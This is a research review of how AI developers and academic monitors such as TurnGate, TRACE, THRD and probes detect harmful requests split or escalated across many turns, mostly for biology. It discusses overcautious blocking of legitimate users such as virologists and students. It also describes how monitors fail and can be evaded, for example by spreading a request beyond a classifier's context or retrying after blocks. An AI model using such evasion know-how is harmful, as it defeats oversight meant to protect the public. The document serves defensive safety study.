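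Nobody found a method that made the final system answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

These tests also did not measure aggregation. All eight target questions were about weapons, and the testers succeeded when the model gave a forbidden answer. A user who collected only acceptable answers and combined them outside the chat would not have counted as a success, and might never have triggered the classifier. The exchange classifier may receive the earlier turns and still not have learned to combine them. The results are good evidence that it recognises forbidden content in context, but hardly any evidence of how it would handle the brewery chat.

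### What developers say about their newest models

Anthropic's current models include two versions of the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. The same questions in the same order may therefore be treated differently depending on which version the user's organisation can access.

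When Fable 5 launched in June, flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which affected under 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users can always tell when the switch happens. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent while still barring dual-use work.

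The differences between one company's models can be larger than that. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, and manual vetting of anyone exempted from the classifiers among the protections for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model that was also in wide use, had a lighter set, which included training to avoid harm and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 4 had noticeably less knowledge of biology, which is a sensible basis for lighter protections if the danger lies in the model's knowledge. Because the safeguards varied by model, a finding about exchange classifiers is of little use for understanding conversations with a model that lacks them.

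OpenAI also checks biology in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that decides whether the text is about biology, followed by a more compute-intensive check only if it is. The amount of context available to the first stage matters a great deal, because text it doesn't classify as biology never reaches the second. For example, the follow-up "And the second one?" is recognizable as a biology question only to someone who has read the previous message.

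The clearest public statement about context from any of these companies concerns cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of GPT-6 Astra, says that the company had improved how its safeguards handle "cross conversation context" and had widened the context its monitoring systems take in for users it considers high-risk. It does not say how many conversations the systems connect, for how long, or whether biology gets the same treatment. OpenAI has more reason to go further in cybersecurity than in biology. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the newest model is at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity but one level lower, at High, for biology and chemistry.

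An outside test of the same model shows why it matters which layers receive the context. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests with the biology classifiers on and off. On one set of high-risk requests, an early version with the classifiers off refused only 2.1 percent, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. With the full safeguards on, every version refused all the requests.

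So the product was protected throughout, but for a while nearly all of its protection against those requests came from the classifiers. If that version had gone on sale, anything the classifiers missed because they lacked context would have reached a model that rarely refused. SecureBio adds that developers sometimes turn classifiers off for trusted users, which leaves only the model's own training as a safeguard.

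Google (2026) describes its approach in more general terms. It trains its models to follow its content policies, and adds filters outside the model and "conditional system instructions", which are extra instructions the system gives the model in certain circumstances. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), written for a model older than the current Gemini 4, includes biological information in one of the four main areas where the company looks for severe risks. Filters and extra instructions can each work with a long or short history, so Google's list of safeguards doesn't show how much of a conversation they take into account.

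The developer of an open-weight model may not control how much of a conversation the safeguards take into account. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the weights, which don't include the filter on the developer's own service. Agarwal (2026) audited Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, both on the developer's own service, which had a filter in front of the model, and on another company's hosting of the official weights, which had none. The results differed enough that Agarwal warned against basing policy on a single score. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the filter, because the model also reasoned before answering in only one of the settings. When the weights are run without a filter, the model's training is the only safeguard left, and the host decides how much of the conversation the model receives.

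Developers have a reason to keep some of this secret. Sharma and colleagues say they left out certain details to protect the system. If a company announced that its classifier read only the last ten turns, an attacker would know to spread a request over more than ten. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for test results. A company could report how its safeguards perform on conversations of 5, 50 and 500 turns without revealing how they work, and customers and regulators would learn more from that than from another assurance that the system has several layers. Outside testers with confidential access could also check the settings directly. Anthropic has already let government institutes in Britain and the United States attack versions of its classifiers.

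### Do safeguards weaken as a conversation grows?

A long conversation can be more likely than a short one to produce a harmful answer, even if the safeguards don't weaken along the way. If a safeguard misses 1 percent of harmful requests, and the misses are independent, someone who makes one harmful request has a 1 percent chance of getting an answer, while someone who makes fifty has a 39 percent chance of getting at least one. The safeguard would be weakening if the same request were more likely to get an answer at turn fifty than at turn one.

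A model's recall declines as the text grows, so it may miss what a new turn adds to a much earlier one. Products also rely on written safety instructions, which the model has to keep applying as the conversation gets longer. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in its own chat product, the product's safety instructions improved the model's behaviour, but an app built by another company may not include them.

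Published tests offer only indirect evidence. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, so a developer evidently can't infer one result from the other. These tests covered Anthropic's whole usage policy, and Anthropic presents them as overall comparisons between models, so they don't show whether the fortieth turn of a conversation is riskier than the fourth. The system card for GPT-6 Astra also has separate sections for fixed and multi-turn attacks, so OpenAI evidently regards them as different problems too. On biology, Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, that none of the major chat models Cisco tested fully withstood multi-turn requests.

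The HarmAmp conversations were too short to show whether safeguards weaken over long conversations, and the test didn't separate weakening from the extra chances to fail that come with more turns. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 English words. That limit covers most chats but only 2 percent of a one-million-token window, and how the probe behaves beyond it is unknown.

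A cleaner experiment would take one request that the model ought to refuse and put it after harmless conversations of different lengths, some about biology and some about an unrelated subject such as gardening. If the model refused less often as the gardening conversations got longer, length itself would be the cause, and a developer could address it by repeating the safety instructions from time to time. If refusals fell only after long conversations about biology, the model would more likely be treating the request as a natural next step in its earlier work, which would call for training on long conversations about biology.

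Some safeguards are unaffected by a conversation's length because they don't read its history. The output classifier of January 2025 read only the reply, and Sharma and colleagues list an attack that depends on very long prompts among those it helps to stop. An exchange classifier with the full history has more evidence, but it can miss what matters in the additional text. Cunningham and colleagues note that a developer could run both kinds together, though they chose the simpler system.

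## At which turn should a monitor step in?

A monitor that receives the whole conversation still has to choose when to act. If it blocks the first question about how brewers store yeast, it stops students and home brewers along with the rare person who wants the brewery's secret. If it waits until that person has every piece, blocking achieves nothing. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen and colleagues trained a monitor called TurnGate to let a conversation run until the last moment when a block still works, and to block it then.

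### The last missing piece

They start from a test of sufficiency. The test takes a harmful goal, the conversation so far, the newest question, and the reply that the model has drafted but not yet sent. The result is 1 if all of this together would be enough to achieve the goal, and 0 if it would not. The closure turn, written t*, is the first turn with a result of 1:

t* = min { t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }

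Here g is the goal and x_t is everything up to and including the draft reply at turn t. If no turn is sufficient, t* is infinite, meaning "never".

Suppose the bakery customer asks about the flours, the resting time, the oven temperature and the water, in that order. The customer needs all four answers to bake the house loaf, so closure comes at turn 4. The assistant can answer the first three questions, which many other customers also ask, as long as it withholds the fourth answer.

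The monitor has to read the draft reply as well as the questions, because the reply can move the closure turn earlier or later. A vague answer about the water would delay closure, while answering the allergy question with the whole recipe card would bring it forward to turn 1. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on an open classifier for replies, includes slowly escalating conversations among the cases where the request looks acceptable but the response is harmful.

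TurnGate delays the reply because it judges a complete draft, whereas Anthropic's classifiers check a reply as it appears. Shen and colleagues built TurnGate on a small model so that the check itself adds little delay, but the user still sees nothing until the draft is finished.

Whoever applies the sufficiency test knows the goal, but TurnGate has only the conversation. It must infer from a few questions about bread whether the next answer would complete something the bakery wants to protect.

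### What each outcome is worth

Mathematicians call deciding when to step in a stopping problem. At every step, someone must stop or continue, and continuing brings both benefits and risks. Shen and colleagues give a value to each of the five ways a conversation can turn out.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Benign conversation, never blocked | + u_ben |
| Harmful conversation, blocked at closure | + u_hit |
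| Benign conversation, blocked (false alarm) | − c_fp |
| Harmful conversation, closure turn let through (miss) | − c_miss |
| Harmful conversation, blocked before closure | − c_early × (1 − φ) |

The best monitor has the highest average value over all conversations. φ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close an early block came to the closure turn, so a block just before closure can carry a smaller penalty than one at the start.

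There are three rules for calculating φ. The strict rule sets φ to zero for an early block. The linear rule divides the turn of the block by the closure turn, and the third rule squares that fraction. *TurnGate*, the project page by Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), illustrates the rules with a conversation that reaches closure at turn 4, like the one in the bakery.

| The monitor blocks at | Strict | Linear | Squared |
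|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Turn 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Turn 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn 5, or never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict rule, refusing to tell the customer how long the dough rests scores the same as giving him the whole recipe. The linear rule gives that refusal half credit, and Shen and colleagues used the linear rule to choose between versions of their monitor.

For training, they spread the values over individual turns. Every turn that the monitor lets through before closure earns u_ben. Passing the closure turn costs c_miss, and blocking it earns u_hit. Suppose, for illustration, that every reward and cost is 1, and add up the turns in the bakery under the linear rule:

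| What the monitor does | Turn by turn | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Passes three turns and blocks the fourth | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
| Passes all four turns | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 | 2 |
| Passes one turn and blocks the second | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |

With these values, a monitor scores higher by giving away the recipe than by blocking at turn 2, because it first collects three rewards for answering harmless questions. That ranking may be right when the recipe is for bread, and a developer would have to set the penalty for a miss above 2.5 to reverse it. For dangerous biology, the penalty would presumably be far higher, and the monitor would learn to block earlier and stop more students. Choosing these values is mostly a judgement about how bad the harm would be.

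### Sixteen thousand simulated conversations

Most safety datasets label either single turns or whole conversations, so Shen and colleagues built one that marks the closure turn. They started with 400 harmful and 400 benign prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection, split evenly between chemistry and cybersecurity. For each harmful prompt, a program simulated a user who pursued the goal over at least two turns and adapted each question to the previous reply. After every turn, a model judged whether the answers were sufficient for that goal, and the dialogue ended once they were. They generated 20 dialogues per harmful prompt, for a total of 8,000 harmful dialogues.

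The 8,000 benign dialogues came from a similar process. They are hard negatives, meaning they share topics and vocabulary with the harmful ones. In one, the user asks three ordinary social-science questions about drug trafficking. TurnGate let the whole dialogue through, while three other monitors blocked it, each at a different turn.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rechecked the harmful labels. It had to agree that the answers were sufficient at the closure turn, and a further check confirmed that they had not been sufficient one turn earlier. The benign dialogues are labeled "never closes" because they grew from benign prompts, so their labels, unlike the harmful ones, depend on what the user wanted rather than on what the answers make possible. If an innocent user happened to collect enough information for a harmful goal, the dataset would still count a block as a false alarm.

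Shen and colleagues set aside 15 percent of the starting prompts for the final test, so no goal in the test had appeared in training. The test has roughly 1,200 harmful and 1,200 benign dialogues, but they come from only 60 prompts of each kind. A few unusual prompts could therefore shift the results more than a reader would expect from the number of dialogues.

### Two stages of training

TurnGate started as Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model with about 4 billion parameters. At each turn it outputs a single token, 0 to block or 1 to pass.

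In the first stage, Shen and colleagues split the dialogues into separate turns and trained the model to make the right decision for each. They gave more weight to decisions with larger rewards or penalties. The model therefore learns about each turn in isolation, even though its decisions affect each other. For example, blocking at turn 2 gives up any reward for turns 3 and 4, and passing turn 3 leads to a turn where a mistake carries a large penalty.

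The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its decisions. Each decision got credit for its own reward plus discounted rewards from later in the recorded dialogue. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its first-stage version.

The monitor missed 37.9 percent of the harmful dialogues after the first stage and 17.7 percent after the second, while letting through almost the same number of benign dialogues. About a third of the improvement came from blocking more harmful dialogues exactly at the closure turn, and the rest came from blocking more of them too early.

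### How the monitors compare

Shen and colleagues ran TurnGate and a range of other monitors on the same test dialogues. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Monitor | Benign: passed | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked too early | Harmful: blocked at closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, with full history and draft reply | 82.6 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
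| GPT-5.2, prompted, with questions only | 64.8 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-dialogue labels | 60.9 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

Llama Guard, Meta's ready-made safety classifier, received the entire conversation and blocked almost nothing. Its excellent score on benign dialogues means little, since a monitor that never blocked anything would score slightly better. A prompted monitor built on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B missed 4.5 percent of harmful dialogues but blocked 97.7 percent of benign ones.

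Giving a capable model the full history wasn't enough either. GPT-5.2 missed nearly four fifths of the harmful dialogues when it had the history and the draft reply, but only about two fifths when it had just the questions. A difference between the prompts is a more likely cause than the extra text. With the full history, GPT-5.2 had to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content. At closure the correct answer may well be no, because the last piece can look as innocent as the others. The questions-only prompt had it judge where the whole series of requests was leading, which made it quicker to block dialogues of any kind, including 35 percent of the benign ones.

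So these results don't show how much TurnGate gains from reading the reply, because Shen and colleagues didn't train a second version that doesn't read it. The best experimental support for reading the reply is still the drop in serious weaknesses that Cunningham and colleagues measured when one classifier read prompts and replies together. The logical argument is stronger than either experiment, because anyone who reads only the customer's messages can't see the recipe card at turn 1.

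The comparison does give good evidence for labelling individual turns. When Shen and colleagues trained the same small model on labels for whole dialogues, it missed few harmful dialogues, but it blocked most of them too early and also blocked 39 percent of the benign ones. It had apparently learned which subjects tend to come up in dialogues that turn harmful.

TurnGate has some of the same tendency. It blocked early almost as often as it blocked at closure. Judging by the published scores, its early blocks came about two turns too soon on average, slightly less than halfway to closure, which is close to refusing the bakery customer at turn 2. A developer who cares only about preventing harm could count both kinds of block and say that TurnGate stopped 82 percent of the harmful dialogues. Stopping a thief too soon wrongs nobody, but an honest customer may begin with the same two questions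 and would be blocked as well.

TurnGate blocked 16.6 percent of the benign dialogues. Since these are hard negatives, its false positive rate on ordinary chat should be much lower. Long sessions are a bigger worry. If a four-turn benign dialogue has a 16.6 percent chance of a false alarm, and every turn carries the same independent risk, a forty-turn session on similar topics has an 84 percent chance of at least one. A chemistry student could easily reach forty turns in an evening. Shen and colleagues leave longer conversations with several purposes to future work.

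### Second attempts

The main test used recorded dialogues, in which the user never reacts to a block. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues let a simulated attacker try a different approach after a refusal. Against TurnGate, the attacker succeeded 26 percent of the time with one round of attempts per goal and just under 68 percent with five rounds. Against the strongest alternative monitor, it succeeded about 77 percent of the time.

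If each round had an independent 26 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed within five rounds 78 percent of the time, so later rounds helped the attacker somewhat less than independent chances would predict. Even so, a monitor that can only block replies, while the same person keeps trying, will often fail to stop a persistent attacker. In this test, a block had no other consequence. A company could also act against the account, which would limit the number of attempts and make each block more effective than it was here.

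### Subjects the monitor hasn't learned

The dataset contains no biology category, so anyone who wants to use TurnGate for biology needs to know how well it transfers to a new subject. Shen and colleagues measured transfer by training TurnGate on one of their two domains and testing it on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Benign passed (%) | Harmful missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 97.4 | 11.8 |
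| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 73.9 | 41.2 |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 92.9 | 20.8 |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 86.3 | 50.3 |

In an unfamiliar domain, the monitor missed two to four times as many harmful dialogues. A monitor trained on chemistry blocked 2.6 percent of benign chemistry dialogues, while one trained on cybersecurity blocked 26.1 percent of them. TurnGate still had better overall scores than the alternatives Shen and colleagues tried in these tests, and it reduced successful attacks in 10 of 12 categories from other public test sets. But a monitor with these error rates would be of little use to a biology department.

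In the same table, the two specialist monitors, each tested on its own subject, would together block about 5 percent of benign dialogues and miss about 16 percent of harmful ones, while the single monitor trained on both subjects blocked 16.6 percent and missed 17.7 percent. Shen and colleagues don't explain the difference, and it could partly reflect chance in training. If the difference holds up, a developer would do better to train a separate monitor on biology than to add biology to a general one.

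Answering this question for biology requires dialogues with closure labels, and published work on biology safeguards has not reached that stage. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a biology classifier that judges each turn without memory of the others. In a small test of multi-turn attacks, it had detected 51.1 percent after the first turn and 97.8 percent by the third. The attacks it detected evidently contained at least one turn that looked harmful by itself. The classifier could still miss a conversation in which every turn stayed below its threshold, and the paper leaves monitoring of whole conversations to future work.

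### Is closure too late?

Some researchers think a monitor should act well before closure. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and defines the right time to step in as a window. The window opens at the first observable sign of danger and closes just before the step that would cause irreversible harm. For example, an agent tidying a disk might find a label marking some files as critical, and several steps later try to delete them without asking. A monitor can step in at any point between the label and the deletion.

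By this standard, some of TurnGate's early blocks might count as well timed. But the 16 language models that Sun and colleagues tested as monitors often stepped in too early. On average, they did so before any sign of danger in 46.6 percent of cases, and they stepped in after the window in fewer than 1 percent. The best of them, GPT-4o, stopped the agent inside the window and correctly identified the danger 40.7 percent of the time.

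Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, describe TurnGate and similar monitors as largely retrospective and try instead to predict failures. After each turn, their system estimates how likely the conversation is to become unsafe within the next three turns. It predicted 88.3 percent of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3 percent of benign conversations. In the combined category for chemical and biological harm, it predicted 77.1 percent of failures, the lowest share of the seven categories, though with fewer false alarms than average.

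Calling TurnGate "retrospective" is a little misleading, because it checks the draft response before the user sees it and can still block the last answer. An earlier warning is useful if the developer can respond to it with something other than a block. For example, the monitor built by Guo and colleagues can ask about the user's purpose, and a warning could also send the conversation to a slower, more careful check. Blocking on a forecast is harder to defend, since it means refusing someone an acceptable answer because other people who asked similar questions went on to ask worse ones.

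Forecasts should also work better for escalation than for aggregation. When a conversation grows steadily more sensitive, a monitor can use the earlier turns to get some idea of where it is heading. In an aggregation case like the bakery example, the monitor may have nothing to base a prediction on until the customer asks about the water.

### Enough for whom?

A closure turn is only as reliable as the judgement that the answers are now sufficient. In this dataset a language model made that judgement, and TurnGate learned to reproduce it. That model and the one that checked its judgements could both be wrong in the same way about what a person needs to know.

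In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested whether language models could detect changes in biology answers, using edits with known effects, such as adding or removing material. When the models had to score several qualities of an answer at once, they got the direction of the change right between 36 and 59 percent of the time, far below the 90 percent he had required beforehand. They did better when they scored one quality at a time using ordered categories. A model that has trouble detecting whether one answer became more or less detailed probably can't reliably assess whether ten answers together contain enough to warrant stepping in.

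Even a monitor that judged the text perfectly would need to know who is reading it, because the closure point varies with what the attacker already knows, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. In the bakery conversation, a professional baker can guess the amount of water from the flour and the oven temperature, so his closure point is turn 3 and a block at turn 4 comes too late. Someone who has never baked may have all four answers and still produce a loaf too dense to eat.

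In biology the second problem can be severe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI users tended to get further through the individual steps, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, but few people in either group could turn the information they had into finished work.

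On computer-based tasks, by contrast, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (Zhang, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). This difference is another reason for caution about extending TurnGate from cybersecurity, where a working program may be all an attacker needs, to laboratory biology.

A developer who labels biology conversations will have to decide how much knowledge to assume the user has. If the labels assume a novice, they will mark closure late or never, and a trained person can collect the last piece before the monitor reacts. The worst-case standard of Glukhov and colleagues assumes the best-informed possible asker. This is safer, but if that asker is expert enough, the labels could mark closure at a vaccine researcher's first question.

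## Which signs of escalation can be detected, and how reliably?

A monitor such as TurnGate has to judge from a handful of messages whether a conversation is heading towards harm. One message is rarely enough to tell, so the monitor must combine many weak signs. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows roughly how quickly these signs can add up and what can go wrong when they do.

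### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one user in 100,000 wants to use biology to cause harm, and such a user is three times as likely as any other user to send each message in a conversation. A monitor starts with odds of 1 to 99,999 that the user intends harm and multiplies those odds by three with each message.

| Turns | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the user is malicious |
|---|---|---|
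| 0 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.24% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 37% |
| 12 | 531,441 | 84% |

No single message is strong evidence of harmful intent, but after ten such messages most companies would want a person to review the conversation. The calculation overstates the strength of the combined evidence.

Multiplying by three for each message is valid only if each one adds new evidence. Someone who asks one question about growing viruses in a laboratory will probably ask several, whatever their reasons, because they are working on that topic. If the first question has a factor of three and each of the nine follow-ups has a factor of only 1.2, the total factor is about 15, and the probability after ten turns is roughly 1 in 6,500.

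The factor of three also depends on who "anyone else" is. Most people don't ask chat models about virology, so anyone who does looks unusual beside them. Among a million users, ten might be malicious and 2,000 might be virologists. If everyone in those two groups asks detailed questions about viruses and nobody else does, the first such question raises the probability of malice from 10 in a million to 10 in 2,010, or about 0.5 percent. Further questions leave it there, because virologists ask them just as often as malicious users do. A monitor that kept comparing the user with the general public would multiply the odds of malice by about 500 with every question. It would put the probability at 71 percent after two questions and above 99 percent after three, and it would be wrong about nearly every virologist.

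A useful sign therefore has to separate malicious users from legitimate people who ask about the same subject. Topic and vocabulary mostly don't.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a simple detector that matches suspicious phrases and scores a conversation by combining its most suspicious turn with the build-up across turns. On 10,654 test conversations, it caught 90.8 percent of the attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the benign conversations, so an attack was about 76 times as likely to be flagged as a benign conversation. That is good performance, but if 1 in 100,000 conversations were an attack, a flagged conversation would still have only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being one.

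### Having a model assess the conversation

One approach is to have a language model read the conversation and write an assessment before the user gets an answer. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do this at every turn. The model first lists any signs of manipulation from a set of eleven that includes emotional pressure, claims of authority, splitting a task into parts, and gradual escalation. It then writes the strongest case that the user means well and the strongest case that they don't, and rates how plausible each case is from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score. A score of 1 or 2 leads to a full answer, 3 to a cautious one, and 4 or 5 to a refusal.

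Miah and colleagues had the model write both cases because models tend to settle on a verdict early and then justify it. Comparing two explanations of the same evidence is also close to what Bayes' theorem requires, but the starting probability is missing. Of the 7,000 conversations they collected for training, 4,000 were attacks, which is a very unusual population to learn from.

TRACE was tested against seven automated attack methods. On average, attackers achieved 74.9 percent of their harmful goals against the unprotected model, 31.4 percent against the best rival defence and 14.5 percent against TRACE. The two methods not used in training succeeded against TRACE about 20 percent of the time. In attack conversations, TRACE flagged at least one sign of manipulation in 4 percent of first turns, rising to 85 percent of seventh turns. In benign conversations, the share stayed near zero throughout.

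That contrast means less because the benign conversations were apparently about ordinary subjects, not sensitive ones. Miah and colleagues checked for over-refusal with single prompts that sound harmful but aren't. TRACE fully answered 93.3 percent of them, about as many as the unprotected model. Neither test covers a person who asks ten legitimate questions about a sensitive subject in one conversation. The list of signs also includes academic pretexts, so the model could record a biologist's truthful reason for asking as a warning sign.

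Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, get similar assessments without training a model. They prompt one to make three judgements: how risky the current request is, from 1 to 5, whether the history suggests an attack, and whether the previous reply may have helped one. A formula then combines them:

risk = current score + (1 − (current score − 1) ÷ 4) × history signals

The part in brackets shrinks from 1 to 0 as the current score rises from 1 to 5, so the history matters most when the latest message looks innocent. For example, if the history signals come to 2, a request with a current score of 1 rises to 3, and one with a score of 3 rises to 4. THRD answers normally when the final score is at most 2, answers with restrictions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. It also adds a penalty if the risk has held steady or risen over three consecutive turns, which is the most literal measure of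 escalation in any of these systems.

Attacks succeeded 73 to 100 percent of the time against two unprotected models, but the same attacks succeeded 0.2 to 4.0 percent of the time against THRD. For one attack method, THRD refused fewer than 30 percent of the attacks at the first turn and caught most of them at the second. Without its judgement of the conversation history, attack success on one model rose from 1.6 to 26.1 percent, so the earlier turns contained useful evidence.

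It is less clear whether THRD detects escalation, because it could get the same results by recognising a dangerous subject whenever one comes up. Ma and colleagues tested this by shuffling the conversation history, which removes any direction it had. Attack success rose from 0.7 to 1.3 percent on one model and from 0.8 to 1.2 percent on the other. They take this to confirm that order matters, but the increase is so small that most of the evidence must have been in the messages' content. The test was also fairly easy, since a defence that judged each turn separately stopped all but about 3 percent of the same attacks.

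Once THRD has refused a request, it refuses everything that follows in that conversation. This rule cut attack success from 5.2 to 1.6 percent, but it also means that one false alarm blocks the rest of an honest user's conversation. Ma and colleagues measured over-refusal on single prompts, where there are no later turns for the rule to block, and found that THRD raised it by 2.8 percentage points on both models. Many of the false alarms came from words like "kill" in a request to kill a computer process. The checks are also slow, taking between 15 and 22 seconds per turn on the hardware they used.

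### The path of a conversation

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each message becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a conversation becomes a path from point to point. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) measured features of these paths, such as their length, their directness and whether they double back. The premise is that when someone steers a chat towards a forbidden subject, the path becomes recognisable before any single message looks dangerous.

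They report their results as the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a detector separates two groups. The detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of harmful cases it catches against the share of benign cases it flags, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. If three harmful conversations score 9, 7 and 4, and three benign ones score 8, 3 and 2, the harmful conversation scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the area is 0.78.

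Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 automated attacks and trained simple classifiers to tell the successful ones from the failures. The classifiers reached an area under the curve of 0.99, but the researchers showed that this was almost entirely due to how the experiment was set up. An attack ended when it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed attack always ran to the limit of eight turns, so the classifiers were in effect measuring conversation length. When the researchers compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the area fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

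The remaining signal was weak but appeared early. The first two turns gave an area under the curve of 0.61, while Llama Guard did no better than chance even with the first four. Ozmen and Majumdar conclude that a monitor could use the conversation's path to flag attacks in progress.

Their experiment doesn't support that yet, because every user in it was an attacker. The classifiers learned something about when a model complies with an attacker, but not how to tell attackers from benign users. A student who asks about genes, then CRISPR, then why her own yeast is failing might well follow the same path from general to specific as an attacker.

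### Signals inside the model

The probes in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ compute a harm score from a model's internal activity, and their training concentrates on the most suspicious moments in an exchange. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Anthropic researchers, found that this focus makes the probes too sensitive to single words. In one example, a novelist who wanted believable names for a made-up disease set off an alarm.

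Their remedy is to require evidence from more than one place. The probe still averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens, but it now takes the mean of the eight highest windows instead of giving most of the weight to the highest. Training also penalizes scores that jump up and down in benign exchanges. The windows overlap, so eight high scores can still come from one short passage, but the change helped considerably.

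He and colleagues mostly report a version of the area under the ROC curve that covers only false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent and gives the lower rates more weight. One can read this score as the average share of harmful exchanges the probe catches while flagging few benign ones. Random guessing would score about 2 percent.

Their chemistry results are the clearest evidence in any of these studies that the comparison group matters. They took one set of attempts to get information about chemical weapons and compared it with several sets of harmless texts. These are the scores for the new probe on Llama 3.1:

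| Harmless texts used for comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| School and college science exam questions | 99.9% |
| Random chats on subjects other than chemistry | 87.6% |
| Very difficult science questions | 81.2% |
| Chats about chemistry | 68.0% |

The probe and the harmful exchanges were the same in every row. A developer could honestly report any of these numbers, but only the last is much help in predicting how the probe would classify a chemist's exchanges.

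The biology results follow the same pattern. The new probe scored 96.0 percent at telling attacks from general chats, but 68.3 percent on a private collection of biology conversations, some of which broke the rules. The two tests used different harmful conversations as well as different benign ones, so the change in comparison group may not account for the whole drop. An older type of probe fell from 93.4 to 19.6 percent, so requiring broader evidence, as the new probe does, helped most on the harder test.

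In use, the probe keeps a running score in which earlier tokens gradually lose weight, and results also improved when that weight fell more slowly. But He and colleagues warn that long professional conversations still cause errors, because sustained technical discussion can produce the same steady signal as planning an attack. Their probes also failed on requests for tips for *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease around the world.

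### Tests on biology

Few researchers have tested multi-turn detectors on biology itself. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BioShield*, describe a firewall that sits between the user and a model for biologists. One language model scores the current request from 1 to 5, another judges whether the intent looks malicious, and a formula adds the scores of recent turns:

risk = α × current score + β × sum of recent scores + λ × intent

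The Greek letters are weights that the developer chooses. If the total reaches a threshold, the firewall first tries to rewrite the request in safer, more general terms, and refuses only if several rewrites fail. A second stage checks the model's reply.

In preliminary tests, 22.7 percent of multi-turn attacks still succeeded with BioShield's first stage in place. This figure is hard to interpret because Das and colleagues don't report how many attacks they ran or how often the attacks succeeded without the firewall. BioShield achieved very little if the success rate without it was 25 percent, but a lot if that rate was 90 percent. They also don't report a false alarm rate, and the second stage was only partly working.

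The formula may cause false alarms because Das and colleagues score questions largely by subject. A doctor's routine question gets 1, a question about growing a disease organism gets 3, and one about altering its genes gets 5. With a weight of 1 on the current request and 0.5 on earlier ones, a microbiologist's fourth question about growing cultures would score 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5. Somebody who opened a conversation with a question about genetic modification would score only 5, unless the intent check added something. A developer might avoid this with careful weights, but simply adding up sensitive topics penalises people who ask many routine questions for their work.

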